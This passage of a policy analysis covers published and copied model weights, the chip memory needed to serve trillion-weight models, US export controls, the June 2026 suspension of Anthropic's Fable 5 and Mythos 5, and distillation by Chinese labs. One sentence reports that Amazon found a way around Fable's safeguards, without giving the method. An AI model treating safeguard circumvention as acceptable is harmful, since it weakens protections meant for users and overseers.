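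Anyone content with a model a few months behind the frontier can use published weights instead of stealing a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, is available to states and groups that could never train anything like it. It can also be hard to tell whether a developer built on such a model or trained its own. According to vc.ru, Herman Gref, who runs Russia's Sberbank, claimed that its rival Yandex merely fine-tunes Chinese models. Yandex denies this.

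### Serving a trillion-weight model

The holder of a copied model still needs chips to run it. For example, the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion one-byte weights take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Each conversation needs additional memory, about 70 kilobytes per token if the model stores conversations as compactly as DeepSeek's V3 does. At that rate, a conversation of 14,000 tokens takes up about 1 gigabyte, and a long agent task of 200,000 tokens takes up about 14 gigabytes.

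Suppose 16 H100s share one copy of the weights. The weights fill 1,000 of their 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 for conversations. To generate one token for each of 280 users, the chips read all 1,280 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond. Each user could get up to 42 tokens a second, or perhaps half that in practice.

| Chip | Memory left in a group of 16 | Chips for a million conversations at once | Chips for a million long agent tasks at once |
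|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 280 GB | 57,000 | 800,000 |
| H20 | 536 GB | 30,000 | 418,000 |
| H200 | 1,256 GB | 13,000 | 178,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,304 GB | 12,000 | 172,000 |
| B300 | 3,608 GB | 4,400 | 62,000 |

These numbers exclude the memory that other software needs, and they depend heavily on how many chips share one copy of the weights. With 64 H100s per copy, a million conversations take about 15,500 chips instead of 57,000, but the chips sharing a copy need fast links between them.

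Chip controls hardly affect a small user. Two rented H100 servers, with 16 chips in total, cost about $26,000 a month in China at the September price and could serve 280 people or run 20 long agent tasks at once. Those chips would need 2,500 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

The controls matter for someone who wants to run millions of AI workers. A million long tasks would take 178,000 H200s, more than three times as many as had reached mainland China under licence by November 2026. Huawei's expected output of 950DTs for the year would support fewer than two million such tasks. Memory determines these limits, so the HBM control restricts the use of copied models more than a threshold based on arithmetic speed does. The H20, which the 2023 threshold allowed, can handle nearly twice as many conversations per chip in this workload as the banned H100.

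### Controls on the models themselves

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A special foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to some weights produced abroad. BIS never enforced the entry, and the November 2026 rule removed both the entry and the product rule, according to Holland & Knight.

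Losing this control probably made little difference to theft, because thieves wouldn't have applied for a licence. The entry would have applied mainly to legal transfers, such as a developer copying its weights to a data centre abroad where they might be easier to steal. The threshold was also a poor measure of capability. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train is right, the entry wouldn't have covered it.

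In June 2026 the US government instead restricted access to finished models, ordering Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for its customers. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards, though Anthropic said other public models had similar weaknesses. The shutdown began on 12 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), and the Commerce Department lifted the control on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose it. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners.

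A government can restrict access to a model much faster than it can restrict compute, because the developer still controls the chips that run the model. Restricting access also denies distillers the answers they want. But the June order cut off customers at home and in allied countries for more than two weeks. It had little effect on legal use in China, where Anthropic already didn't offer Claude, and it would not have affected a stolen copy.

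Washington cannot order the developers of published Chinese models to cut off access. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that US policymakers have discussed restrictions since Kimi K3 came out. A source at a Chinese laboratory thought Congress might make it illegal to download or deploy such models, since removing them from the internet would be difficult. Nvidia opposes such restrictions and has a commercial reason to, because American businesses that run Chinese models need chips. A ban could protect American users from hidden flaws and take business from Chinese developers, but it would not make the models worse or stop people outside the United States from using them.

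### Do chip controls encourage copying?

In theory, export controls should make actors more likely to copy an existing model, because an actor in the earlier decision model compares the cost of every available route and the controls make chips more expensive. Published weights cost almost nothing, so the controls can deter most actors only from seeking a model better than the best published one.

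The evidence that chip controls have driven Chinese companies to copy models is weak. The agencies say the Chinese campaigns have been running since at least late 2024. By then the first chip controls were two years old, but models worth copying had also become available, so the timing doesn't show which of the two prompted the campaigns. Alibaba, the largest distiller in Anthropic's figures, is also one of the Chinese companies with the most computing power. If a shortage of chips were the main motive, smaller developers should be copying more heavily relative to their size, but the published counts don't show whether they are. American businesses can buy any chips they like and still use Chinese open models, largely because the models are cheap.

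Distillation would save money even for a developer with unlimited chips, so relaxing the controls probably wouldn't end it. Some developers may already combine distillation with advanced chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. All three have also been accused of distillation. If both sets of claims are true, blocking either distillation or access to the chips would slow these companies down.
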